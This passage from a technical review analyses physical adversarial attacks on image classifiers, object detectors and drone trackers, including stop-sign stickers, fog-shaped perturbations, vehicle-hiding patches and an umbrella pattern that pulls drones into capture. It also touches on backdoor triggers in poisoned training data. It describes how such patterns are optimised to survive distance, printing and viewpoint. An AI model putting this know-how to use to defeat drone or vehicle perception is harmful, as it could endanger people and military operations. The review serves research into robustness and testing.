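| Turtle, meant to look like a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, meant to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

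The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time. A moving viewpoint therefore gave no protection by itself, which answered the question Lu and colleagues had left open, at least for classifiers. The method gives no guarantee outside the simulated range. For the turtle, that range covered every angle, and brightness from half to double. The simulated camera distance varied by only 20%, whereas a drone that closes from 500 metres to 50 changes its distance tenfold.

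A later experiment shows how much an attack's success can depend on simulating the right disturbance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a small repeat of Kurakin and colleagues' test, with six printed images and 113 phone photographs. Ordinary digital attacks failed once printed. The researchers then computed the loss from the model's answers to the printed and photographed version, and the model's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The new attacks worked poorly as digital files, for which they had not been optimized. Kurakin and colleagues had found that many ordinary attacks survive printing. Six images are too few to overturn that finding, but printers and cameras evidently differ in how much of a faint pattern they preserve.

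### Stickers on a real stop sign

An attacker who works on an existing object can't repaint the background and may be able to cover only part of the surface. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these limits into the objective:

minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ],  with xᵢ drawn from X.

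The last term is again the average over conditions. X is a collection of images of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. Some are altered by computer, but Eykholt and colleagues also included real photographs because simulation can miss subtle physical effects. Tᵢ tilts and scales the perturbation δ to match the sign in image xᵢ. The optimisation reduces L, the loss for the label the attacker wants.

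M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that restricts the perturbation to the permitted area. The size of that area limits the attack, and so does its position, because some parts of a sign influence the classifier more than others. A mask shaped like graffiti makes the pattern less suspicious to people.

The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up the products. A colour that matches a printable one contributes zero, because one of its distances is zero. Colours that the printer can't reproduce raise the score, which steers the optimisation away from patterns that can't be printed accurately. Paint, fabric and camouflage netting would each have their own, probably smaller, set of colours.

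The researchers tested signs from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also filmed from a car that approached from about 76 metres at up to 32 kilometres an hour, and classified every tenth frame. They had trained both classifiers themselves, one on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. An attack counted as successful if the classifier read "stop" as a particular speed limit:

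| Pattern | Classifier | Fixed positions | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, like a faded stop sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

A person had cropped every image to the sign before classification. With looser, semi-random cropping, the targeted success rate of the black and white stickers fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively.

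*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, by Lu, Sibai and colleagues (October 2017), tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing had removed most of the effect of distance and slant before the image reached the classifier. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are never quite centred, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64, so an attacker may have more pixels to overcome.

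They also doubted that a network's errors could stay consistent across a continuous range of angles and distances, and thought close cropping was a simpler explanation for the results. The turtle is evidence against that doubt, since nobody designed its pattern for a single view. Networks learn from objects photographed at many angles, and whatever keeps their correct answers stable across angles may also keep their errors stable.

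By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had themselves fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, including with physical objects, though only with large perturbations. Eykholt's group also reported that an improved version of its method worked against YOLO. The sceptics had been right about ordinary attacks and those particular stickers, but wrong to suspect that detectors might be impossible to fool.

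Later reviews adopted this conclusion. In *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (2019), Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, including one from the US Army Research Laboratory, note that standard attacks work poorly when distance, angle and brightness vary, and that the key is to include such changes in the optimisation. Of the 50 classical attacks in their table, Yan and Yin mark only two as physical: the basic iterative method, whose adversarial images Kurakin and colleagues printed, and expectation over transformation.

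### Stable in one respect and fragile in another

An attack is stable only against particular changes, such as sensor noise, viewpoint, distance, weather, the passage of time or a different model. A high success rate under one of these is weak evidence that the attack will work under the others.

In digital tests by Kurakin and colleagues, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of iterative attacks. This makes sense because a change of contrast multiplies the attack's pattern and the picture by the same factor, while blur averages neighbouring pixels and so cancels fine detail.

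An attack can become more or less effective with distance. Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti stickers made the classifier report the attacker's chosen speed limit in only one of five positions at 5 feet, but in all seven positions between 15 and 40 feet. A sticker meant to make a coffee mug register as a cash machine worked better at close range, succeeding in all eight positions up to 20 inches away but in only two of six beyond that. The classifier never recognised the mug correctly, so an attacker who only wanted to hide it would have succeeded at every distance.

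The stop-sign stickers worked well from a moving car but failed when Lu and colleagues tried them on a different model. This dependence on the model is probably the most serious weakness for a military attacker, since the opponent's weights are usually secret. The attacker can average over several substitute models as well as over physical conditions. This should make the attack more likely to transfer, but the real target may still fall outside the range the substitutes cover.

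*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that avoids the problem of distance. The attacker puts a sticker with small dots on the camera instead of on the object, so the pattern stays in the same place and at the same size in every frame. Someone has to sabotage the vehicle beforehand, in a depot or factory, so a truck crew could not use this attack against a drone overhead.

Over a few seconds, the attack has to fool enough consecutive frames that the tracker can't bridge the gap. Over weeks, paint fades, mud covers the pattern, and the opponent may install a new model. The experiments with the turtle and the stop signs did not test such ageing. An attacker could in principle simulate mud and fading when designing the pattern, but even a pattern in perfect condition might fail against a new model.

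### How many pixels a patch covers

A camera can't pass on detail that it doesn't resolve, so distance limits even a perfectly optimised pattern. Take a square patch with sides of 1 metre, facing a camera whose detector works on frames of 640 by 640 pixels. If the camera's angle of view is α, the frame is 2R·tan(α/2) metres wide at distance R, and the patch is

n = 640 / (2R·tan(α/2))

pixels across. The number of pixels it covers is n², which falls to a quarter whenever the distance doubles.

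| Distance | Wide view (60°) | Zoomed in (6°) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 22 × 22, about 490 pixels | 244 × 244, about 60,000 |
| 50 m | 11 × 11, about 120 | 122 × 122, about 15,000 |
| 100 m | 5.5 × 5.5, about 31 | 61 × 61, about 3,700 |
| 200 m | 2.8 × 2.8, about 8 | 31 × 31, about 930 |
| 500 m | 1.1 × 1.1, about 1 | 12 × 12, about 150 |

A camera needs at least two pixels, one for each stripe, to distinguish a light stripe from a dark one. In the wide view, a 1-metre patch has room for one such pair at 200 metres, and at 500 metres it is a single dot of its average colour. Any two patterns with the same average colour then give the network the same input, so optimising the pattern's detail has no effect. The stop-sign classifiers had 32 by 32 pixels for the whole sign. The patch covers that many only within 17 metres in the wide view, or within about 190 metres when zoomed in. A slanted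 view, vibration or haze shortens these distances.

Distance shrinks the target as well as the patch, so the defender has trouble too. Suppose the detector needs a truck to be 20 pixels long and the pattern needs to be 10 pixels across. In the wide view, the detector finds a 6-metre truck from about 166 metres, and the patch starts to work at about 55. A drone approaching at 20 metres a second can therefore detect the truck for about five and a half seconds, or 165 frames, before the patch takes effect. Lu and colleagues had this kind of gap in mind when they argued that voting over frames would protect a car.

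An attacker can narrow the gap with a larger patch or a coarser pattern. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, one attack worked better from farther away. YOLO detected 70% as many attacked signs as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as many at 1.5 metres. The researchers attributed this to the pattern's coarser detail, though only nine clean signs were detectable at the longer distance. Optimisation favours coarse shapes automatically if the simulated range includes distant views. But a 1-metre patch still covers no more than one pixel of a wide-angle camera's image at 500 metres, so an attack on such a camera has to cover a much larger surface or work only when the drone is close. Aircraft cameras usually view objects from farther away than car cameras do, so a flight trial such as RAND's is more relevant to aircraft than any stop-sign test.

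### Fog, and attacks shaped like fog

The early physical tests largely did not control the weather. Kurakin and colleagues worked indoors, Lu and colleagues took their photographs in normal driving conditions, and Eykholt and colleagues didn't control the outdoor light. None of them varied rain or fog, but we can roughly estimate the effect of fog from optics.

Fog lowers a pattern's contrast by scattering light out of the path between the object and the camera and adding a uniform grey. Visibility, V, is usually defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so a pattern at distance R keeps about e^(−3R/V) of its contrast. With a visibility of 1 kilometre, the upper limit of what meteorologists call fog, 55% remains at 200 metres and 22% at 500.

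Fog doesn't change the camera's own noise. In the flat-boundary model, an attack that overshoots the boundary by 2σ in clear air overshoots by 1.1σ in fog at 200 metres and by 0.45σ at 500 metres. It survives in 98% of frames in clear air, 86% at 200 metres in fog and 67% at 500 metres. These figures assume a patch large enough to resolve and a boundary that scales with contrast. Fog also makes the truck harder to recognise, so a lower survival rate for the attack doesn't mean that the drone recognises the truck better. The effect of rain is harder to estimate because drops on the lens distort the picture and wet paint reflects the sky.

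Weather can also be the attack. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained a network to turn sunny road pictures into foggy ones, using real photographs of fog around Zurich. They added a term to its training that rewarded fog for changing the answer of a steering model, which predicts how far to turn the wheel:

total loss = (1 − α) · (loss for unrealistic fog) + α · (θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|).

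N is the steering model, φ(x) is the foggy version of picture x, and θ is the smallest change in steering the researchers wanted, 0.5 radians or about 30 degrees. The weight α, here 0.2, balances realism against the effect on steering. When α was 0.5, the pictures no longer looked realistic. The researchers don't limit how much any single pixel can change. They require only that a person would give the same answer for both pictures, which here means that a driver should steer the same way.

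The optimised fog shifted the predicted steering angle by an average of 1.09 radians for one model and 0.76 for another, compared with fog from the same kind of network without the extra term. Ordinary fog also causes errors, so this comparison isolates the effect of the optimisation. Training the steering models on the generated fog cut the average deviation from 1.81 radians to 0.17 for the first model and from 1.88 to 0.20 for the second. However, the test fog came from the same generator and all the pictures were digital, so the retrained models might do less well in real fog.

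*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) applies a related idea to the classification of aerial and satellite images. Its method, FogFool, starts with smooth random patterns at several scales, which are often used to draw clouds in computer graphics, and adjusts them over 20 gradient steps. It then blends the result into the image at a chosen strength. FogFool has no fixed limit on the change per pixel either, and thick fog of any shape hides the ground. A fair test therefore needs to compare the attack with random fog of equal density.

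Attacks that use computed fog patterns are unlikely to threaten a drone in flight unless the opponent can alter its images, because no one can arrange real fog to match a pattern, and smoke drifts. They are more useful to testers, who can search for the kinds of fog that a model handles worst instead of waiting for them to occur. Someone painting an adversarial pattern on a truck could also borrow the large, smooth shapes of fog patterns, which should survive blur and distance better than fine detail.

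## What a persistent attack does to the chance of completing a mission

The success rates for the printed turtle and the altered stop signs measure the share of images on which the attack worked. A commander who sends out a drone needs to know the chance that it will find the truck and keep tracking it. Calculating that chance from a success rate requires facts that attack experiments seldom report, especially whether the model's errors occur one at a time or in long runs.

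### Reliability, availability and dependability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. When the stated time is the length of a mission, engineers speak of mission reliability. For parts that fail at a constant rate λ, the reliability over a time t is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

If a drone's motors and electronics fail on average once in 100 flying hours, the drone has a 98% chance (e^(−0.02)) of completing a two-hour flight without such a failure.

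Availability is the probability that a system is in working order when needed. In the long run, it equals the average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A drone that runs for 100 hours between failures and then spends 25 in the workshop has an availability of 80%. Drones can also be unavailable for a task when all their hardware works. If a new camouflage pattern defeats their perception model and retraining takes three weeks, they can't do their job against that target during that time.

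Computer scientists use "dependability" broadly to mean the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust, which includes reliability, availability, safety and ease of repair. Some military engineers use it only for the probability that a system working at the start of a mission will keep working during it.

Accuracy per image is the share of test images that the model labels correctly. It doesn't account for the mission's length or task, and it covers only the conditions in the test set. In a ten-minute flight at 30 frames a second, a detector with 99% accuracy gets 180 of 18,000 frames wrong. The tracker bridges these errors if they are far apart, but if they are all consecutive, the drone loses the truck for six seconds and the pursuit ends.

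Ordinary fault monitoring may not detect the difference either. Bagchi and colleagues divide the results of an unhandled disturbance into hard failures, in which the system crashes or hangs, and soft failures, in which it misses a deadline. A fooled detector fits neither category because it gives a wrong answer on time.

### Field accuracy without an attacker

The best-known field figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images and other data. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and 30% of the time in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures quoted by The Kyiv Independent.

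Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that algorithms that worked well enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, she said, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms missed objects in snow and couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Scores recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models.

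A model will not be accurate in conditions missing from its training data, such as freezing weather, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force.

Maven mostly helps analysts, who can check what it finds. There are fewer results from software running on board a vehicle. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses attempts to move Maven's algorithms onto American drones. Manson says automatic target recognition on the drones has not been successful, although the software sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. She told The Wire China that one drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

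These figures all come from journalists, and none has a published test method. It isn't clear whether "accuracy" counts false alarms, or how hard the images were. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy because it had no baseline for human performance, which makes the 84% for soldiers hard to interpret. The figures are good evidence that unfamiliar surroundings can cut a detector's performance by half or more, but weak evidence of how any particular vehicle performs now.

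Per-frame detection rates are a poor measure of whether a mission will succeed. Suppose a detector recognises tanks in snow in 30% of video frames. Because the snow is the same in every frame, the detector may recognise three tanks in ten all the time and never recognise the rest, in which case a drone sent after one particular tank will probably fail. If each frame were instead an independent try, the chance of missing the tank for a whole second of video at 30 frames per second would be 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000.

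An attack can only prevent detections that would otherwise have happened. If a drone would have found the tank in 30% of missions, the attack can lower its success rate by at most 30 percentage points. A drone's failure to find a tank in a snowfield is therefore weak evidence that an adversarial pattern works, because the drone might have missed the tank without it.

### One frame in a hundred

Whether frames are independent also determines how to read an argument that sceptics of adversarial attacks have found persuasive. In the 2022 RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues doubt that a moving vehicle could carry a suitable pattern at all. They add that even if it could, and the attack worked 99% of the time, the opposing AI would correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough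 for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track.

An endnote gives the assumptions, which are 30 frames a second and uncorrelated errors. One frame in a hundred is then correct, and a hundred frames last 3.3 seconds. This is an average. About 37% of the gaps between correct frames are longer than that, and 5% are longer than ten seconds. If s is the success rate in each frame, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for n frames in a row is

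P(never seen) = sⁿ.

For a minute of video, n is 1,800 and 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰ is about 1 in 70 million. On these assumptions the attack is hopeless.

Another pattern might hide the truck for the whole minute in 99 passes out of 100 and fail completely in the other. The drone's detector would again be wrong in 99% of all frames, so the attack success rate would be the same. The truck would have a 99% chance of going unseen during a pass.

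The average success rate does not determine an attack's chance of hiding a truck for a full minute. At a rate of 99%, that chance could be anywhere from zero (if the detector correctly finds the truck in exactly every hundredth frame) to 99%. An attack with a lower average rate can also be more likely to hide the truck for the whole minute. A pattern that hides the truck completely in 60% of passes and does nothing in the others has a success rate of only 60%, but it will keep the truck hidden for a minute far more often than an attack that has an independent 99% chance of success in each frame.

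Which case is more realistic depends on why the attack fails. Sensor noise is new in every frame, so failures caused by it are roughly independent. The pattern, the model's weights and the weather hardly change between frames, and the view changes slowly. If a drone circles a truck at a radius of 200 metres and a speed of 20 metres a second, its viewing angle changes by less than 0.2 degrees per frame. Suppose the pattern works from every direction except a wedge of 3.6 degrees, which is 1% of the circle. The drone crosses the wedge in 0.6 seconds, so the attack fails for about 19 frames in a row, once per lap. A drone that flies past in a straight line may never enter the wedge.

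Even where grain is the only thing that varies, 99% is an odd place for an attacker to stop. In the flat-boundary model, a success rate of 99% corresponds to an overshoot of only 2.3σ. A somewhat stronger pattern changes the result completely:

| Overshoot | Success per frame | Chance of staying hidden for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3σ | 99% | 1 in 70 million |
| 3σ | 99.87% | 9% |
| 4σ | 99.997% | 94% |
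| 5σ | 99.99997% | 99.95% |

An experiment with a few hundred photographs could hardly tell the last three rows apart, because all three would probably show a success rate at or just below 100%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test their tracking claim on video, and independence is the assumption that favours it most. Their broader case against adversarial patches rests on evidence other than this calculation, mainly a flight trial.

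### What a tracker makes of rare detections

Detectors produce stray boxes, so trackers commonly wait for several detections before they report an object to the planner. If a tracker requires three in a row, and each frame has an independent 1% chance of a correct detection, the chance that any given three frames are all correct is one in a million. A minute of video has 1,798 places where such a run could start, so the tracker confirms the truck in about 0.2% of passes.

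Independent errors therefore help the drone glimpse the truck but prevent it from acting on the glimpse. For cases between the extremes, suppose that correct frames come in runs. We vary the average run length while keeping the overall share of correct frames at 1%, and assume that the chance of switching between "hidden" and "seen" is constant from frame to frame.

| How the correct frames fall | Average time hidden between runs | At least one detection in 60 seconds | Three in a row in 60 seconds |
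|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3.3 seconds | Practically certain | 0.2% |
| In runs of about 10 frames | 33 seconds | 84% | 77% |
| In runs of about 30 frames | 99 seconds | 46% | 43% |
| In runs of about 100 frames | 5.5 minutes | 17% | 17% |
| All in 1% of passes | The whole pass | 1% | 1% |

With this tracker, an attack works best when its failures are completely scattered or confined to a few passes, and worst in between, when each failure lasts a third of a second. Assuming that failures are independent therefore makes the attack look nearly perfect with this kind of tracker, although the same assumption made it look useless without one.

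Zhang and colleagues' "clever" algorithm would presumably use a looser rule. If the tracker needs three detections within any ten frames, it confirms the truck in about 6% of independent passes. If it needs only two within a second, it confirms the truck in more than 97%. But a looser rule also accepts more false alarms, so if the detector puts a stray box near the same spot in 1% of frames, the tracker will also confirm trucks that don't exist. The algorithm also has to decide which detections belong to the same truck. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, and detections that far apart are easy to match on an empty desert road but difficult to match in a convoy.

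The table also applies to attacks that cause false positives. If an attack succeeds in only 1% of frames, but its successes come in runs of about ten frames, the tracker confirms a phantom truck in 77% of one-minute passes.

When a drone is already following the truck, its tracker drops the truck only after, say, 30 consecutive frames without a detection. An attack that succeeds on each frame independently with 99% probability has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of suppressing the first 30 frames, so the drone will probably lose the truck after one second. At a success rate of 90%, the chance falls to 4%, and at 50% it is about one in a billion. Occasional detections don't help much here, because the drone has to steer continuously.

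Whether one clear frame every 3.3 seconds is enough depends on the mission. Zhang and colleagues describe an aircraft that searches for a valuable target while people review every positive detection, and one clear frame might be enough for that. A strike drone flying the last 500 metres at 20 metres a second would get seven or eight clear frames and would have to fly without a usable image between them.

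### From a wrong box to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack can mislead a planner by hiding an object. It can also corrupt the object's reported position, speed or label, all of which the planner uses, while the detector still reports an object.

Position errors can grow after the attack has ended. A 640-pixel-wide frame from a 60-degree camera covers 231 metres at a distance of 200 metres, or about 36 centimetres per pixel. If an attack shifts the truck's bounding box sideways by 50 pixels over one second, a stationary truck appears to have moved 18 metres, and the tracker infers a speed of 18 metres a second. If the detector then loses the truck, the tracker keeps predicting along that false course until it drops the track, and the drone turns to follow an empty patch of road. This failure requires the shift to come before the lost detection, and a per-frame success rate doesn't record the order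 of errors.

Wrong labels contributed to a fatal accident that involved no attacker. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the accident from the US investigators' report. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Whenever it classified her as "other", it also treated her as stationary. By the time it classified her correctly, it had too little history of her movement to predict that she would cross the car's path.

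A count of missed detections would have made the car look much better than it was, because the software had registered an object there for several seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep past positions when the label changes, and the investigators reported that this change would have prevented the collision. An attacker who understood the original rule could have caused the same failure by making the label change repeatedly, without hiding the object.

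The rest of the vehicle can also compensate for a detector's errors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks meant to make a car overlook stop signs or pedestrians. Earlier studies had mostly measured the share of frames in which the detector failed, but this one used a complete driving system in a closed loop, where each steering or braking decision changes what the camera records next. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at the usual speeds for roads with stop signs, although the best had an average success rate of more than 70% against the detector alone.

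A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the attack succeeds in 70% of frames, the detector still finds the sign in the other 30%. If those frames are independent, a tracker that needs three detections in a row gets them after 51 frames on average, or 1.7 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 24 metres in that time. If the sign is first detectable from 80 metres, the car still has room to stop, and later misses matter little once the tracker has registered the sign.

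The study is the strongest available evidence that success against a detector overstates the danger to a vehicle, but it doesn't show that vehicles are safe. The researchers traced the failures to limitations in the design of earlier attack patterns, and proposed a new attack, SysAdv, designed to account for the whole driving system. A stop sign is also relatively easy for the defender because it stands still, may already be on the car's map, and has to be noticed only once, while a drone pursuing a truck has none of these advantages.

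An attacker who can alter the images inside a vehicle can target its movements directly. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that malware on board can change each camera frame before it reaches the detector. The vehicle steers to keep the detector's box around its target centred and at a certain size, so a false box in the right place pulls it off course. The attacking software learns by trial and error, with a reward based on the vehicle's state, such as its position or a collision. It alters the image only when it estimates that a perturbation is likely to work. Yoon and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with a small drone in an office.

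This attacker doesn't need a high success rate across all frames, because it can stay idle for most of the flight and interfere when a wrong turn matters. But assuming malware is demanding, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy with that kind of access to a network could launch more destructive attacks than altering pixels. The work is more useful for showing how to measure an attack, by where the vehicle ends up, than for predicting what a truck crew will do.

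### Why past failure rates mislead

Engineers normally estimate reliability from experience. If 300 missions in a row succeed, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, provided that future missions resemble the past ones. This assumption mostly holds for motors, because a bearing wears out at much the same rate against any enemy.

For perception, the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

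F = Σ p(c) · f(c),

where p(c) is the share of missions flown in condition c and f(c) is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose 90% of missions take place in clear weather and fail 2% of the time, 9% take place in snow and fail 20% of the time, and in 1% the truck carries an effective pattern and the drone fails 95% of the time. The overall failure rate is 4.6%. If the opponent then paints the pattern on every truck, the rate rises to 95%, although nothing about the drone has changed. The past record measured the average over conditions, and the opponent gets to pick the worst of them.

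The mix of inputs can also change without an attack. The National Academies list gradual changes in landscape, dirt on sensors and updates to sensor software as causes of declining performance, and add that models can't robustly detect when an input is unlike their training data. Snow falls regardless of how well a detector handles it, but an opponent looks for a weakness and, once they find it, uses it again.

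They may not need the model's weights to do this. Crews can compare the trucks the drones hit with the ones they pass over, and copy whatever the survivors had in common. This is slow and unreliable, since a drone can miss for many reasons and the crews don't learn which one applied. The 95% is therefore an upper limit that an opponent with good information might approach, and the true rate will lie between the old average and that limit.

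Successful attacks can also be missing from the record. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks that hide objects are hard to discover because they are designed to go unnoticed. If a drone flies over a hidden truck and detects nothing, its log looks the same as if the road had been empty. The flight counts as a success unless someone later establishes that the truck was there.

Backdoors are the extreme case. An attacker who has poisoned the training data can make a model behave normally until a chosen trigger, such as a particular marking, appears in the image. Nobody can estimate the model's failure rate with the trigger present from its failure rate in ordinary use. The National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

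Sending more drones doesn't necessarily help either. If each of ten drones has an independent 50% chance of missing a truck, all ten miss it about once in a thousand attempts. But if they all run the same model and the pattern fools it, one drone's miss makes the other nine much more likely to miss too. In the worst case, the chance that all ten miss stays at 50%.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, calls for evaluation in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Anyone reporting a reliability figure from such tests still has to name the attacks that the testers tried, because those attacks are part of the "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability, just like temperature and wind.

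## Drones and surveillance aircraft: trials, field use and the dispute over practicality

Researchers disagree about whether military aircraft have to withstand adversarial patterns. Zhang and colleagues argued in a 2022 RAND report that patterns for hiding objects are possible in theory but rarely practical. They imagined one side using AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted communications for a valuable target that the other side was trying to hide.

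The study gives four reasons for doubting that adversarial patterns are a practical way to hide: the attacker has to know a lot about the model, patterns stop working when the camera is far away, retraining removes a pattern's effect once somebody notices it, and simpler ways of deceiving a sensor cost less and often work better. It also uses the argument about one correct frame every 3.3 seconds, and combining several sensors is expected to make hiding harder. The study leaves out decoys and other false positives, so its conclusion applies only to hiding.

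### How much the attacker has to know

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of knowledge on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a simple network that classified 73% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method five times, varying what the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
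| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would get 10% right, so even the attacker who knew nothing reduced the network's accuracy to little better than chance. The researchers concede in an endnote that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage. Their experiment therefore only weakly supports the premise.

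The experiment is also a poor model of an aircraft, because the attacker could change every pixel of every image. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's substitute network may have been very similar to the target. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%.

They also tried a defence against stolen weights, in which the owner trains several models on separate parts of the data, deploys one and keeps the others in reserve. With three models, each had only a third of the data, and accuracy fell to between 10% and 12% under the attack without inside knowledge, which is the more likely kind.

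Later experiments support the premise better. In the tests below, patterns made for one tracker or camera lost much of their effect on another. An opponent who captures an unencrypted module, as Ukrainian investigators have done, can sometimes overcome this limitation.

### The Jeep flights

Zhang and colleagues tested patterns outdoors by driving a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert. They fixed some patterns to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, and designed the patterns with full knowledge of all three. They optimised one pattern for changes of scale, using the method of Athalye and colleagues.

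When the researchers added the patterns digitally to the detectors' own image collections, detection rates fell to nearly zero, but the printed versions were much less effective. In example frames taken from about 100 feet (30 metres) up, two of the detectors identified the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them clearly.

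When a Jeep appears as two boxes, the tracker might confuse them, but a drone that flew towards either box would still reach the Jeep. The published results for the printed patterns are example frames and an approximate height limit. They don't include detection rates for each height, so it is unclear how often the patterns worked even below 100 feet.

The detectors weren't ideal either. None had a category for Jeeps, two had been trained on satellite images of mostly urban areas, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. All three still located the Jeep in most of the frames without patterns.

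Zhang and colleagues then scaled the result up to a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet (7.6 kilometres), which might view its target from as far as 250 kilometres away. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

This estimate depends on the aircraft's lens. If the aircraft zooms in until a truck looks as large as the Jeep did from 30 metres, a pattern on the truck's roof should work about as well as it did on the Jeep, apart from the effects of haze and vibration. The pattern would need to be the size of a football field only if the aircraft searched with a view so wide that the truck looked tiny, and if its detector could still find the truck at that size.

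The researchers recommend a detector that identifies targets at the smallest possible scale. Alternatively, the owner could run several models at different scales and compare their results. Distance therefore protects a system well if it is designed to exploit distance, but much less if it has to zoom in before it recognises anything.

### Drones that come close

Small drones fly much closer to their targets than surveillance aircraft do. A quadcopter watching a road from 25 metres up stays within the range where RAND's patterns had some effect. Closeness matters less for a strike drone than it might seem.

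If a pattern on a truck works only within 30 metres and the drone approaches at 20 metres a second, the pattern has 1.5 seconds to work before impact. A tracker that runs at 30 frames a second and drops a target after 30 frames without a detection would drop the truck when the drone is 10 metres away, half a second before impact. A parked truck would almost certainly be hit. A moving truck would have to brake or turn during those 1.5 seconds, because the tracker extrapolates its course until the track ends.

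If a larger pattern or a longer lens extended the range to 150 metres, the drone would lose the truck with 130 metres still to fly. The distance premise is wrong for small drones that stay close, but it is wrong for strike drones only if the pattern works from well beyond 30 metres.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on drones that follow a person at short range. The drone's tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone moves to keep that box centred in the picture and at a constant size. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella. The software treats the smaller box as a person moving away, so the drone flies closer.

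They flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started inside | Started inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started inside | Started inside | 80% |

Nine metres is within reach of a net gun, and the researchers caught the Mini with one. Each drone made ten flights, so the percentages are rough. Six out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

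Only one of the printed patterns fooled the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues had optimised it against MixFormer, an openly available tracker, and the result resembled a small standing person. Because of this resemblance, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from a quirk of the network and how much from the pattern acting as an ordinary decoy.

In digital tests, an umbrella showing a plain photograph of the person scored 36% on the researchers' measure, compared with 54% for the full attack. The measure averages success over many thresholds for the size of the box and the tracker's confidence. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph's score fell to 13% and the attack's to 34%. Optimisation clearly helped, especially in unfamiliar surroundings, but the photograph also had some effect. Testing the commercial drones against a plain photograph would be a useful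 comparison.

The full attack scored 4% on average against trackers it wasn't made for. A simpler version, without the feature that strengthens the pull as the drone approaches, scored 34% on the trackers it was made for and 13% on others. The pattern that fooled the commercial drones was of this simpler kind. An attacker who doesn't know which tracker the drone uses may therefore do better with a less powerful pattern.

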